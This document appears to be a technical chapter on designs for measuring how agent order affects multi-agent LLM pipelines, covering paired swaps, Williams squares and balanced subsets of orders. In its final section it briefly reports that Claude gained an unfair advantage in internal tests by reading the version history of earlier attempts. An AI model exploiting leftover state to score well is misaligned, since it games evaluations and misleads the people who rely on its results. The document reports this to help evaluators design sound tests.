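Often an evaluator only needs to compare two orders, such as the current one and a proposed replacement. Survey researchers have done this for decades with split-ballot experiments. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe these as giving different forms of a question to comparable samples of people and comparing the answers. To test order, the researcher randomly assigns half the sample to each order.

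The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published a classic example of a question-order effect in 1981. They asked Americans a general question about whether they approved of abortion for a woman who wanted no more children, and a specific question about abortion in the case of a birth defect. According to the counts in *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982), about 61% of 305 people said yes to the general question when it came first, but only 48% of 293 did when it came second. The difference is 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of 4.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

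Schuman and Presser suggested that people who had just approved of abortion for birth defects left that reason out when they considered the general question. If so, the drop should appear only among people who had approved. Smith found a drop of 13.1 points in that group and one of 12.8 points among people who had not approved, which counts against the explanation. But the second group had only 99 people, and the standard error of its drop is about 6.5 points.

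The order of the answer options can matter too. Kalton and Schuman report a slight preference for the first option in written lists. In four questions that interviewers read aloud, they report that putting an option first increased its share of answers by only about 2%. Other experiments with spoken questions found a preference for the last option. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* reports that this preference was more common when the wording encouraged people to hear every option before deciding.

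Surveys give each question order to a different group of respondents because people remember their earlier answers, so asking the same person again does not produce a fresh measurement. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, treat it as a basic property of opinion polls that, for many questions, people repeat their earlier answer when asked again, even after a different question in between. But Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested 325 people and found support for the opposite prediction, that an intervening question can make the repeated answer uncertain.

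A language model has no such memory unless the surrounding software stores something. If the evaluator starts every run with an empty conversation and resets any files and databases, the pipeline can handle the same task in both orders without one run affecting the other. A paired swap is therefore possible for most pipelines and is usually the better design.

### When and how to split the tasks

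A split-ballot test is still the right choice when a task can't be repeated under the same conditions. The pipeline may keep a memory that the evaluator has no means of erasing. A run may also change a live environment, for instance by sending an email or spending part of a budget. Some tasks can only be used once, such as a real employee's request that needs a single binding decision. In these cases, the evaluator can proceed as follows:

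1. Group the tasks into strata (groups of similar difficulty), using only information from before the experiment, such as the price of the requested tool.
2. Shuffle the tasks within each stratum, then assign half to ABCD and half to DCBA.
3. Run each task once under its assigned order, mixing the two orders over time so that a model update affects both.
4. Subtract one order's approval rate from the other's.

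The difference has this standard error, where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of tasks:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For a fixed number of tasks, equal groups give the smallest standard error when approval rates are similar. With 200 tasks, a split of 150 to 50 raises the standard error by about 15% compared with 100 to 100.

Stratifying the assignment keeps one order from getting more of the easy requests by chance. Suppose the pipeline approves 90% of routine requests and 34% of contested ones, and the test set has 100 of each. Without strata, the standard error of the difference between orders is about 6.9 points. With strata, if the evaluator calculates the difference separately for routine and contested requests and averages the two, the standard error falls to 5.6 points. If the evaluator assigns tasks by stratum but still uses the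 plain formula above, the result overstates the uncertainty.

The strata can also show whether order affects some tasks more than others. Smith compared subgroups this way in a survey where half the respondents answered six statements about feeling powerless or left out before saying how much confidence they had in major companies. This order lowered the share with a great deal of confidence by 23 percentage points among people who agreed with three of the statements, but raised it by 11.5 points among those who agreed with none. The reversal could be chance, since that last group had only 108 people, but if it is real, the average for the whole sample understates how much order matters.

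Grouping the requests by something that happened during the run, such as whether security reviewer A objected, can produce groups that contain different kinds of requests under the two orders, because A may object more often when it comments last than when it comments first. Smith notes the same problem in an experiment where order changed the answers to both questions.

A split-ballot test can't measure the flip rate, because no task runs under both orders, so it misses changes that cancel out.

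### Running both orders on every task

In a paired swap, the evaluator runs every task under both orders, much as a crossover trial in medicine gives each patient both treatments. Chance should decide which order runs first on each task. The results go into a two-by-two table that keeps the two decisions on each task together. Here is an invented data set of 200 requests:

| | Approved under DCBA | Rejected under DCBA | Total |
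|---|---|---|---|
| Approved under ABCD | 104 | 30 | 134 |
| Rejected under ABCD | 10 | 56 | 66 |
| Total | 114 | 86 | 200 |

The approval rate is 67% under ABCD and 57% under DCBA. The 160 requests with the same decision in both orders contribute nothing to the difference of 10 points, which comes entirely from the 30 requests approved only under ABCD and the 10 approved only under DCBA. With b and c for these two counts and n for the number of tasks:

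- difference = (b − c)/n = (30 − 10)/200 = 0.10
- variance = (b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n² = (40 − 2)/40,000 = 0.00095

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 3.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points.

McNemar's test checks whether the split between b and c could be due to chance. If order makes no difference, a request that changes is equally likely to change in either direction, so the 40 changes should behave like 40 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then occur about 0.2% of the time. When the number of changes is reasonably large, the evaluator can instead calculate (b − c)²/(b + c), which is 10 here, and compare it with 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

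McNemar's test doesn't need a same-order control, unlike the flip rate (20% here over two orders), because chance changes in opposite directions tend to balance. But it also misses an order effect whose changes balance, so the evaluator should report the flip rate as well.

Suppose the evaluator had instead split the 200 requests into two typical halves and run one half in each order. The pipeline would approve 67 of 100 under ABCD and 57 of 100 under DCBA. The difference is again 10 points, but its standard error is 6.8, so the confidence interval, −3 to 23 points, includes zero. Part of the paired swap's advantage comes from using twice as many runs, so the table also compares the designs with the same number of runs, assuming the same rates throughout.

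| Design | Tasks | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-ballot | 200 | 200 | 6.8 points |
| Paired swap | 100 | 200 | 4.4 points |
| Split-ballot | 400 | 400 | 4.8 points |
| Paired swap | 200 | 400 | 3.1 points |

The paired swap's advantage over a split-ballot test with the same number of runs depends on how much the requests differ in their chance of approval. If every request had the same chance, about 95 decisions would change instead of 40, and the standard error for 200 tasks would be 4.8 points, the same as for a split-ballot test with 400 runs.

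A common mistake is to run a paired swap and then analyse the 400 results as if they came from 400 different tasks. This gives a standard error of 4.8 points instead of 3.1 and wastes most of the benefit of pairing.

### Crossing labels with slots

If the first slot is always labeled "A" and the second "B", swapping the candidates can't show whether a judge prefers a slot or a label. To distinguish the two, the evaluator has to cross labels with slots, so that each label appears in each slot equally often. With two candidates, X and Y, this takes four prompts. The table shows which candidate three imaginary judges would pick.

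| Prompt | Judge that prefers X's content | Judge that always picks the second slot | Judge that always picks "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first as "A", Y second as "B" | X | Y | Y |
| Y first as "A", X second as "B" | X | X | X |
| X first as "B", Y second as "A" | X | Y | X |
| Y first as "B", X second as "A" | X | X | Y |

The two biased judges behave identically on the first two prompts, which are an ordinary swap, and differ only on the last two. An evaluator who can't run all four prompts on every pair can use the usual labels on a random half of the pairs and the reversed labels on the other half, swapping the candidates in both halves.

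The same problem arises in the reviewer pipeline if the decider's prompt labels the comments "Reviewer 1" to "Reviewer 4". Moving the security comment from first to last then also changes its label, and the decider may treat "Reviewer 1" as the most senior. Headings such as "Security" and "Cost" avoid this because they move with the comments.

### Position lock: when balancing hides the bias

A model that always gives the same letter looks neutral when the evaluator averages its answers over a balanced design. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found this in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas without a right answer, such as fairness versus greater overall benefit. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 times in each option order, with one letter per answer. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. It therefore chose each option exactly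 50% of the time, the same average as a model with no preference between them.

Researchers often summarise such choices by how far they are from an even split. Won and colleagues call their version extremity. For each dilemma, they take the share of runs in which the model chose a given option, measure its distance from 0.5 and double it, then average over the dilemmas. The result is 1 if the model always chooses the same option within each dilemma, and 0 if it chooses both equally often. A low value can mean that the model is undecided or that it ignores the options.

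To tell these apart, they also measure position lock, the share of dilemmas on which a model's most common letter is the same in both arrangements. With 20 runs per arrangement, a completely undecided model has a 34% chance of appearing locked on any given dilemma, so it would appear locked on about 6 of the 18 by luck. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 11, both more than chance would readily explain. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 9, which chance could explain.

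They then retested these three models with other software settings. The table gives the number of locked dilemmas out of 18, with extremity in parentheses.

| Model | Original client program | Direct connection, no reasoning | Direct connection, reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 (0.34) | 7 (0.66) | 4 (0.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (0.48) | 5 (0.79) | 3 (0.67) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 (0.06) | Not available | 4 (0.63) |

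Allowing reasoning reduced the lock, but for the two Claude models, much of the improvement came earlier, when the researchers switched from Anthropic's command-line program to a direct connection with reasoning still off. Even when allowed to reason, Claude Opus 4.8 did so on only 18% of prompts. The client program can therefore matter as much as the reasoning setting, so an evaluator should test a model through the same software that the pipeline uses.

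This problem may be smaller in newer models. In English, Claude Opus 5 was locked on at most one dilemma at every reasoning setting, including the two settings where it never reasoned. In Korean, the language of the main experiment, it was locked on three. Won and colleagues take this as a sign that locking persists in later models, but a few locked dilemmas could also be due to chance.

Refusals can also look like position lock. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of 40 runs on one dilemma, but the researchers' original software recorded a stray "A" or "B" from its explanations as a choice, which made the model appear locked. Saving the full responses and counting refusals separately prevents this error. The study can't distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a slot, because it used only two arrangements of each dilemma.

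A decider can also always follow the comment in a particular slot. Suppose it follows the last comment it reads, and reviewers A and D each recommend approval on 60% of requests. If the evaluator saves the comments and shows them to the decider in both orders, ABCD and DCBA, the approval rate is 60% in each, so McNemar's test detects no difference. But the decision changes on every request where A and D disagree. Comparing each decision with the recommendation in each slot would reveal that the decider follows the last one.

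### The QQ equality

Two questions in one conversation can affect each other's answers, and psychologists have found a regularity in these effects called the QQ ("quantum question") equality. It holds when people are equally likely to answer yes to one question and no to the other whichever question comes first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) illustrates it with a 1997 Gallup split-ballot poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy.

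| Answers | Clinton question first (447 people) | Gore question first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| **Answers differ** | **22.1%** | **22.5%** |

Order clearly affected answers about Gore, whom 76% called honest when his question came first and 67% when it came second. But the share of people who answered the two questions differently was nearly the same in both orders. The difference was 0.3 points with a standard error of 2.8, so this poll alone can't rule out a true difference of 5 points. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) provides stronger evidence, since this share barely changed with order across 72 data sets, most of them national surveys.

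Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum physics, without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. The simplest version represents a person's belief as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction, with "yes" and "no" to the same question at right angles. Giving an answer turns the arrow to that answer's direction. The chance of giving a particular answer next is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's direction. If the two "yes" directions are θ apart, so are the two "no" directions. After either answer, the chance of giving the same answer to the other question is cos²θ, and the chance of giving a different one is 1 − cos²θ, whichever question came first.

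This version is too simple to fit the poll, in which 92% of the people who said yes to Clinton also said yes to Gore, but only 62% of those who said no to Clinton also said no to Gore. This version requires the two figures to be equal, but they can differ in the full proof because it allows more dimensions.

The proof assumes that only the earlier question changes how people approach the later one. In a poll about two banned baseball players, the interviewer also gave some background on each player just before asking about him. In one order, 34% of people answered the two questions differently, compared with 19% in the other. The theory predicts this clear violation because the background information breaks the proof's assumption.

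*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026) treats the equality as a signature of quantum-like thinking, but Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a much more ordinary process also satisfies it. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability r and otherwise answer the second question independently. If the questions have "yes" rates p and q when asked alone, the two answers differ with probability (1 − r)(p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)), which is the same in either order. Satisfying the equality therefore doesn't identify the cause. This process doesn't fit people well, since it predicts larger order effects where p and q are further apart, a pattern nearly absent from the survey data.

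Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, with 18 pairs of questions. He read the model's probabilities for the two possible answers to the first question instead of sampling answers. He then put each answer into the conversation in turn and read the probabilities for the second question. The equality held to within 2 percentage points for 5 pairs and failed for 13.

These results give little evidence of how the model weighs the questions, because its answers were saturated, meaning almost certain. On 17 of the 18 pairs, it gave one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. Prompting it to answer as a survey respondent left 7 of 8 pairs saturated. When every answer is nearly certain, the chance that two answers differ is close to 0 or 1 in each order, so the equality tends to hold almost exactly or fail by a large margin. A survey instead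 averages over many people who disagree.

The answer labels also distorted the results. Kang ran 13 of the pairs twice, swapping which answer was labeled "A" and which "B", and for four pairs the swap changed the conclusion about whether the equality held. For one pair, the chance that the answers differed was 56 percentage points lower in one question order than in the other. With the labels swapped, it was 92 points higher in that same order. Averaging the two differences gives an increase of 18 points, which hides the fact that the order effect changed direction with the labels.

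The equality also doesn't test whether order matters. One pair satisfied it almost perfectly even though the "yes" rate for each question moved by 39 points between orders. To find out whether question order affects a model, an evaluator should compare the answers to each question between orders, and should check for saturation before treating the model's probabilities like survey results. There is no reason to expect the equality to hold for the reviewer pipeline, because each reviewer adds new information, as the interviewer did in the baseball poll.

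## Latin squares and other designs for three or more agents

A paired swap covers only two of the 24 possible orders of the four reviewers. An evaluator who wants a fair average over all 24, or wants to know which reviewer to put in each slot, usually starts with a Latin square, a set of K orders for K agents in which each agent appears in each slot exactly once.

### Building a rotation and a Williams square

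The simplest Latin square is a rotation. The evaluator starts with one order and repeatedly moves the first agent to the end, which gives ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each agent appears once in each position, but the agents mostly keep the same neighbours. B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, and A never comes directly after B.

A Williams square also balances the neighbours. For an even number of agents, it takes three steps:

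1. Arrange the agents in a circle, so that A follows D.
2. Write the first order as a zigzag: the first agent, the second, the last, then the third. For four agents this is ABDC, and for six it is ABFCED.
3. Make each further order by replacing every letter with the next one on the circle. ABDC becomes BCAD, then CDBA, then DACB.

In the four orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, each agent appears once in every slot. The neighbours are AB, BD and DC in the first order; BC, CA and AD in the second; CD, DB and BA in the third; and DA, AC and CB in the fourth. These are all 12 possible ordered pairs, once each. The square also contains the reverse of each of its orders, since ABDC backwards is CDBA and BCAD backwards is DACB.

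| | Rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|---|
| Times each agent stands in each slot | 1 | 1 |
| Times B comes directly after A | 3 | 1 |
| Times A comes directly after B | 0 | 1 |
| Orders with A anywhere before B | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Contains the reverse of each order | No | Yes |

With an odd number of agents, the smallest set with all these properties has 2K orders, because slot balance requires a multiple of K and pairing each order with its reverse requires an even number. For five agents, the evaluator can write the zigzag ABECD and its successors BCADE, CDBEA, DECAB and EADBC, then add the reverse of all five. For three agents, the set contains all six possible orders.

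The square should be written with placeholders, and the agents should be randomly assigned to them again for each task. With numbers as placeholders, the square is 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132. If the shuffle for one task makes C number 1, A number 2, D number 3 and B number 4, the pipeline runs that task in the orders CABD, ADCB, DBAC and BCDA. Four agents have six different squares of this kind, and each of the 24 possible orders belongs to exactly one of them. Random assignment therefore gives every order the same chance of use, so the average over many tasks doesn't depend on which four orders the evaluator wrote down first. Using the six squares equally often works even better than choosing among them at random. The evaluator should also randomise which of a task's four runs happens first.

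### When some orders are impossible

A Latin square still works when some stages must run in a fixed order. If a researcher must finish before any reviewer starts, and the decider must come last, the evaluator builds the square from the reviewers only.

A dependency among the reviewers is harder to handle. Suppose C can estimate the cost only after A has set its security conditions. BCAD and CDBA are then invalid. The two orders left in the square, ABDC and DACB, are no longer balanced, since B never comments first. The reversal balance can't be restored, because reversing any valid order puts C before A.

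It is better to delete the invalid orders from the full list of 24 and choose from the 12 that remain. One good choice is BADC, DABC, BACD, DACB, ABCD and ADCB. These six orders form three pairs, and the two orders in each pair differ only in swapping B and D. For any two agents, the proportion of orders in which one comes before the other is the same in the six as in the 12. For example, B comes before A in a third of each. *Design and analysis for constrained order-of-addition experiments* (2025) develops models and subsets for such constraints, and finds in survey data that the order of pairs of questions significantly affected the scores.

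### One outcome for each order

The main change when an evaluator borrows a classical Latin square is that it yields fewer measurements. In the classical design, every cell yields one. Williams designed his squares for experiments in which each subject receives several treatments in succession, as Voelkel explains in *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017). If the researcher measures the response after each treatment, a four-treatment square gives 16 measurements. The reviewer pipeline makes one decision at the end of each order, so the same square gives only four.

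For four agents, the four orders in a Latin square are enough for a fair average if effects depend only on position. Suppose the pipeline approves 60% of requests, plus 8 percentage points if A comments first and minus 4 if C comments last (invented figures). Each of these happens in a quarter of all 24 orders, so the average is 60 + 2 − 1 = 61%. Each also happens in one of the square's four orders, so the square gives the same average.

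| Design | Approval rate in each order | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ABCD 68%, BCDA 60%, CDAB 60%, DABC 56% | 61% |
| Williams square | ABDC 64%, BCAD 60%, CDBA 60%, DACB 60% | 61% |

If the outcome is a sum of slot effects, both designs give exactly the right average from a sixth of the orders, because each combination of agent and slot appears once.

Neither design can identify the cause of a difference, though. In the Williams square, ABDC scores 4 points above the other orders. That could be because A is first, B is second, D is third or C is last, or because two larger effects partly cancel, as they do here. Repeating the same four orders on more tasks makes the 4-point estimate more precise but doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

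If each reviewer in a pipeline records its own recommendation, every cell has a measurement, and the evaluator can analyse the recommendations by agent and slot in the classical way. The results describe these recommendations, which may not change in the same way as the decider's verdict.

Many studies need to average out order effects but not measure them. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to interpret 15 invented psychotherapy cases. The prompt listed ten schools of therapy to choose from, and a model might favor whichever came first. The researchers therefore ran each of the ten orders in a Williams square three times per case and model, for 7,200 runs in all. They wanted to know how much the models differed, so they did not need to know which school gained from which position.

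### What a rotation leaves in the average

A Latin square gives the correct average only if the order effects are slot effects. *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a small data set that shows other order effects. Three small models answered questions in turn: Qwen3-8B (Q), Llama 3.1 8B (L) and SmolLM2-1.7B (S). In one condition, each model saw only the previous model's answer, and only the last model's answer was scored. The table gives the scores for all six orders on 100 MMLU questions.

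| Last model | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | QLS 56%, LQS 48% | 52.0% |
| Llama | QSL 74%, SQL 76% | 75.0% |
| Qwen | LSQ 78%, SLQ 75% | 76.5% |

Scores depend most on which model comes last. They were about 24 points lower when SmolLM2 came last than when either of the others did. Liang and colleagues also tested a condition in which each model saw all earlier answers, and ran both conditions on a set of mathematics problems. In these three additional tests, the drop was 24 to 27 points. SmolLM2 is by far the smallest of the three models and scored only 29% to 41% on MMLU on its own, so the drop is largely due to putting the weakest model last.

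The mean of the six scores is 67.8%. An evaluator who could run only three orders might use one of two rotations. QLS, LSQ and SQL average 70.0%, while QSL, SLQ and LQS average 65.7%. Slot effects can't explain the difference, because each model occupies each slot once in either rotation.

The rotations differ in their direction around the circle. In the first, Q comes before L in two of the three orders, L before S in two, and S before Q in two. In the second, each of these happens in only one order. Over all six orders, the three precedence effects are:

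- Q before L: +1.7 points
- L before S: −14.3 points
- S before Q: +17.0 points

The three effects add up to 4.3 points, equal to the gap between the two rotations. If each model only had its own tendency to help more when it came earlier, the sum would be zero. With q, l and s as those tendencies, the effects would be q − l, l − s and s − q, which cancel. A nonzero sum indicates a precedence cycle, in which the outcome improves when Q precedes L, L precedes S and S precedes Q. No ranking of the three models can describe this pattern. Moving the first model to the end keeps the same cyclic order, so the average over a rotation still contains the whole cycle effect. Adding the reverse of each order cancels it.

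These data illustrate the arithmetic of a cycle well, but they are weak evidence that these models have one, because with only 100 questions the cycle could be due to chance. The standard error of the gap between the rotations would be about 3.7 points if each order had its own sample of questions, and smaller if all six orders shared the same questions. In the other three tests, the same gap was +2.3, −2.3 and −2.7 points.

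### How much Williams squares improve on rotation

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, worked out which order effects each design removes from an average. They divide the variation across all K! orders into separate parts:

| Part of the variation | Rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|---|
| Slot effects | Removes all | Removes all |
| Precedence cycles | Keeps all | Removes all |
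| Effects of two items standing side by side, in either order | Keeps 75% for four items, 83% for six | Removes all |
| More complicated patterns | Keeps some | Keeps some |

The two designs leave the same number of independent patterns in the average (5 for four items and 119 for six), so a Williams square isn't better for every pipeline. It is better when order effects are mostly simple, because it leaves only complicated patterns. According to Yuan and Yuan, the effects in real language models are mostly simple.

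They also prove that the total variation equals the variation among the orders within a design plus the error left in the design's average. In Liang and colleagues' data, the variance across the six orders is 132.1. The average variance within a rotation is 127.4, and the remaining 4.7 is the squared error of the rotation averages. An evaluator who tests order sensitivity with a rotation will therefore miss exactly the effects that the rotation fails to average out. In an extreme case, a pipeline that scores 70% in every order of one rotation and 60% in every order of the other would look completely insensitive to order when tested with either rotation.

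Yuan and Yuan tested the designs on seven models with downloadable weights, using 500 MMLU-Pro questions per model, each with six answer options. For each question, they averaged the model's probabilities for the options over six orders, relabelling the options at random. The table shows how much of the order variance remained in that average. The flip rate is the share of questions on which two averages from different relabellings gave different answers.

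| Model | Variance left, rotation | Variance left, Williams | Flip rate, rotation | Flip rate, Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.5% | 5.2% | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.1% | 6.6% | 13.8% | 9.4% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 9.1% | 3.6% | 23.3% | 16.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 9.8% | 4.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Nemotron-3-30B | 7.7% | 2.9% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.6% | 4.6% | 16.9% | 11.1% |
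| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 2.0% | 28.1% | 20.2% |

Williams squares left less variance than rotation on every model, with the same number of orders. Six orders picked at random left 16% to 17% of the variance, more than rotation did. A related square that starts with ACBEFD instead of the zigzag order left slightly less variance than the Williams square on five of the seven models, but the differences were at most 0.7 percentage points.

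Five of the models also acted as judges, each choosing the best of four answers on 500 tasks. Here Yuan and Yuan ran all 24 orders, so they could calculate the remaining variance exactly.

| Judge | Variance left, rotation | Variance left, Williams | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.3% | 4.9% | 83.9% | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 10.2% | 7.7% | 82.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
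| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 3.3% | 49.1% | 61.9% | 62.0% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 10.8% | 5.6% | 55.1% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.7% | 5.0% | 42.8% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from averaging over more than one order. Going from one order to a rotation added 2 to 13 points, and going from a rotation to a Williams square added at most about one more point.

Before collecting the main data, Yuan and Yuan registered eight tests with fixed pass marks, and five failed, including the test of accuracy. Across the seven models, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 0.69 percentage points higher with Williams squares than with rotations, but the p-value was 0.027 and the plan required less than 0.01. The difference wasn't significant for any single model. Williams squares bring an average closer to the model's answer over all orders, but that answer may be wrong.

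Another registered test failed to show that precedence cycles explain why rotation did worse than randomly chosen pairs of reversed orders on Qwen3.8-27B. However, using every order of the options on 192 questions, the researchers found that cycles were large enough to account for the whole difference between rotation and Williams squares in three models. The other three failures concerned whether precedence measurements carried over to a different judging prompt, and how well a small pilot could predict the ranking of designs. Williams squares clearly passed the test of whether they leave less variance on the two strongest models.

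These experiments reordered fixed text within a prompt, and the models answered without reasoning first. Nobody has measured how large precedence cycles are when agents take turns and respond to one another. The benefit varies by setting and is small when a judge scores several answers in a batch. Still, for an even number of agents, a Williams square needs no more orders than a rotation, so there is little reason to prefer a rotation.

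If each task can be run only twice, a random order and its reverse are a good choice. All five judges changed their answers less often with such a pair than with two successive orders of a rotation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the flip rate was 34.1% with the reversed pair and 41.4% with the rotation.

### Finding the agent or slot responsible

To find out what causes an order effect, an evaluator needs a statistical model of the outcome and enough different orders to estimate its parameters. The pairwise-order model, which Van Nostrand proposed in 1995, has one parameter for each two agents:

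outcome = average + sum over all pairs of (precedence parameter × z)

For the pair A and C, z is +1 if A comes before C and −1 if C comes before A. Moving A from after C to before it therefore changes the outcome by twice the pair's parameter, if all other pairs keep their order. Four agents form six pairs, so the model has seven parameters including the average. The model suits the example in which A's demand for an audit raises C's cost estimate.

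The slot model instead adds a separate effect for each agent in each slot, and suits a decider that gives extra weight to the last comment. Four agents and four slots give 16 effects, but only 9 can vary freely. The effects are deviations from an average, so they must sum to zero across the slots for each agent and across the agents for each slot. With the average, this makes 10 parameters.

Fitting a model requires at least as many distinct orders as the model has parameters, though some sets that meet this minimum are still insufficient. The "balanced subset" in the table is the smallest set that keeps the balance of the full list for the pairwise-order model.

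| Agents | Parameters, pairwise-order model | Parameters, slot model | Balanced subset | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| 5 | 11 | 17 | 12 | 120 |
| 6 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 720 |
| 7 | 22 | 37 | 24 | 5,040 |

A Williams square for four agents has too few orders to estimate all six pairwise precedence effects. Reversing an order switches which agent comes first in every pair, so comparing an order with its reverse gives one equation about the six effects, and the square contains only two such comparisons. An evaluator who wants every order to appear with its reverse needs at least six reversed pairs, or 12 orders, to estimate all the effects.

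### Choosing a subset of orders

In Van Nostrand's method, the evaluator treats each pair of agents as a switch with two settings, such as "A before B" and "B before A", takes a standard fraction of all combinations of settings, and deletes the impossible ones, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. Five agents form ten pairs, which give 1,024 combinations. Voelkel reports that Van Nostrand examined eight sets of 128 combinations, each of which contained only 13 to 17 possible orders. The sets with 13 orders couldn't be used to estimate all the effects. The others could, but with 65% to 80% more variance per run than the full list of 120 orders.

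Voelkel replaced this procedure, which relied partly on luck, with a direct criterion. For any two pairs of agents, the subset should contain each combination of their orders in the same proportion as the full list does. For example, A comes before both B and C in a third of all orders, so it should also do so in a third of the subset. With four or more agents, a subset can meet this criterion only if its number of orders is a multiple of 12.

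Peng, Mukerjee and Lin prove in *Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* that, under the pairwise-order model, no choice of orders gives more information per run than the full list, and that balanced subsets match it. They also give a recipe. For four agents, the evaluator splits them into two pairs, which is possible in three ways, and writes four orders for each split:

| Split | Orders |
|---|---|
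| AB and CD | ABCD, BADC, DCAB, CDBA |
| AC and BD | ACBD, CADB, DBAC, BDCA |
| AD and BC | ADBC, DACB, CBAD, BCDA |

In these 12 orders, each agent comes before each other agent six times and stands in each slot three times. The set is also sufficient to estimate all 10 parameters of the slot model, so an evaluator who doesn't know which kind of effect to expect can try both models on the same data. The evaluator can also run the three rows on different days. If the provider updates a model in between and all approval rates rise by the same amount, the estimated precedence effects don't change.

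The balanced subsets for five to seven agents have too few orders for the slot model. For five agents, the evaluator can instead use the 20 rotations of ABCDE, ACEBD, ADBEC and AEDCB. Every ordered pair of agents appears exactly once in any two slots, which is enough to estimate the model's 17 parameters. But these orders can't separate all ten precedence effects, because rotating an order doesn't change the cyclic sequence of agents.

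The number of orders an evaluator can test is not always a multiple of 12. Georgiou, Evangelaras and Stylianou (2026) prove in *Exact optimality and foldover designs in order-of-addition experiments* that adding any one order to a balanced subset, even one already in it, gives the best possible set of that size for the pairwise-order model. The natural choice is the order the company uses in production, which then gets an extra measurement. Removing an order may not give the best set. For five agents, some sets of 11 orders are better than a balanced subset of 12 with one order removed.

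They also study sets in which every order appears with its reverse. With such a set, an influence that is the same in both directions, such as a penalty whenever A and B comment next to each other, does not bias the estimated precedence effects. For most numbers of runs, the estimates are somewhat less precise than they could be if the pairwise-order model is correct.

Most of this theory comes from fields such as chemistry, where each run is expensive. In a pipeline, running a new order costs no more than repeating an old one. If the evaluator relabels a Williams square for each task and records the order of every run, an experiment with many tasks will cover all 24 orders, and the evaluator can fit either model to the pooled results. With 200 tasks, each order gets about 33 runs. A fixed subset of orders is more useful when there are few tasks, or when the evaluator wants to compare individual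 orders on the same tasks.

### Which design to use

| Aim | Design | Orders for four agents | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the present order with one alternative | Paired swap | 2 | No information about the other 22 orders |
| Get a fair average from two runs per task | A random order and its reverse, drawn afresh for each task | 2 per task | Some slot effects remain within each task |
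| Get a fair average with less noise | Williams square, relabelled for each task; with an odd K, 2K orders | 4 per task | Four fixed orders can't identify a cause |
| Decide which agent should come before which | Balanced subset with the pairwise-order model | 12 (at least 7) | Misses effects that depend on exact slots |
| Decide which agent belongs in which slot | The same 12 orders with the slot model | 12 (at least 10) | Five or more agents need a different, larger set |
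| Find causes with many tasks and few runs on each | Williams squares, relabelled and pooled over tasks | 4 per task, 24 overall | Few runs of each order |
| Find the best or worst order without relying on a model | Every order | 24 | Rarely affordable for five or more agents |
| Respect a dependency between agents | Subset chosen from the valid orders only | Depends on the dependency | Reversal balance is impossible |

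## Carryover within a run and between runs

All these designs assume that every run starts from the same state, but an earlier run may leave something behind that affects a later one. Evaluators have to treat such leftovers differently from the messages that agents pass to one another on purpose.

Carryover from one reviewer to the next within a run is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, and clearing the reviewers' inputs between turns would remove it. But carryover between runs is a fault. If reviewer A saves a note about one request and finds it while reviewing the next, the second decision depends on which request came first. A pipeline can also drift, meaning its behavior changes over time regardless of earlier runs, for instance because the provider updates the model without notice.

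Some pipelines, such as an assistant that works through a day's tasks in one session, keep their memory between tasks in normal use. The evaluator then studies the order of the tasks, so counts each session as one run and resets the pipeline only between sessions.

### What earlier runs leave behind

State left over from earlier runs can raise scores as well as lower them. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history of earlier attempts. Runs that share a machine can also affect one another. If ten runs fail because the machine ran out of memory, the failures are not independent.

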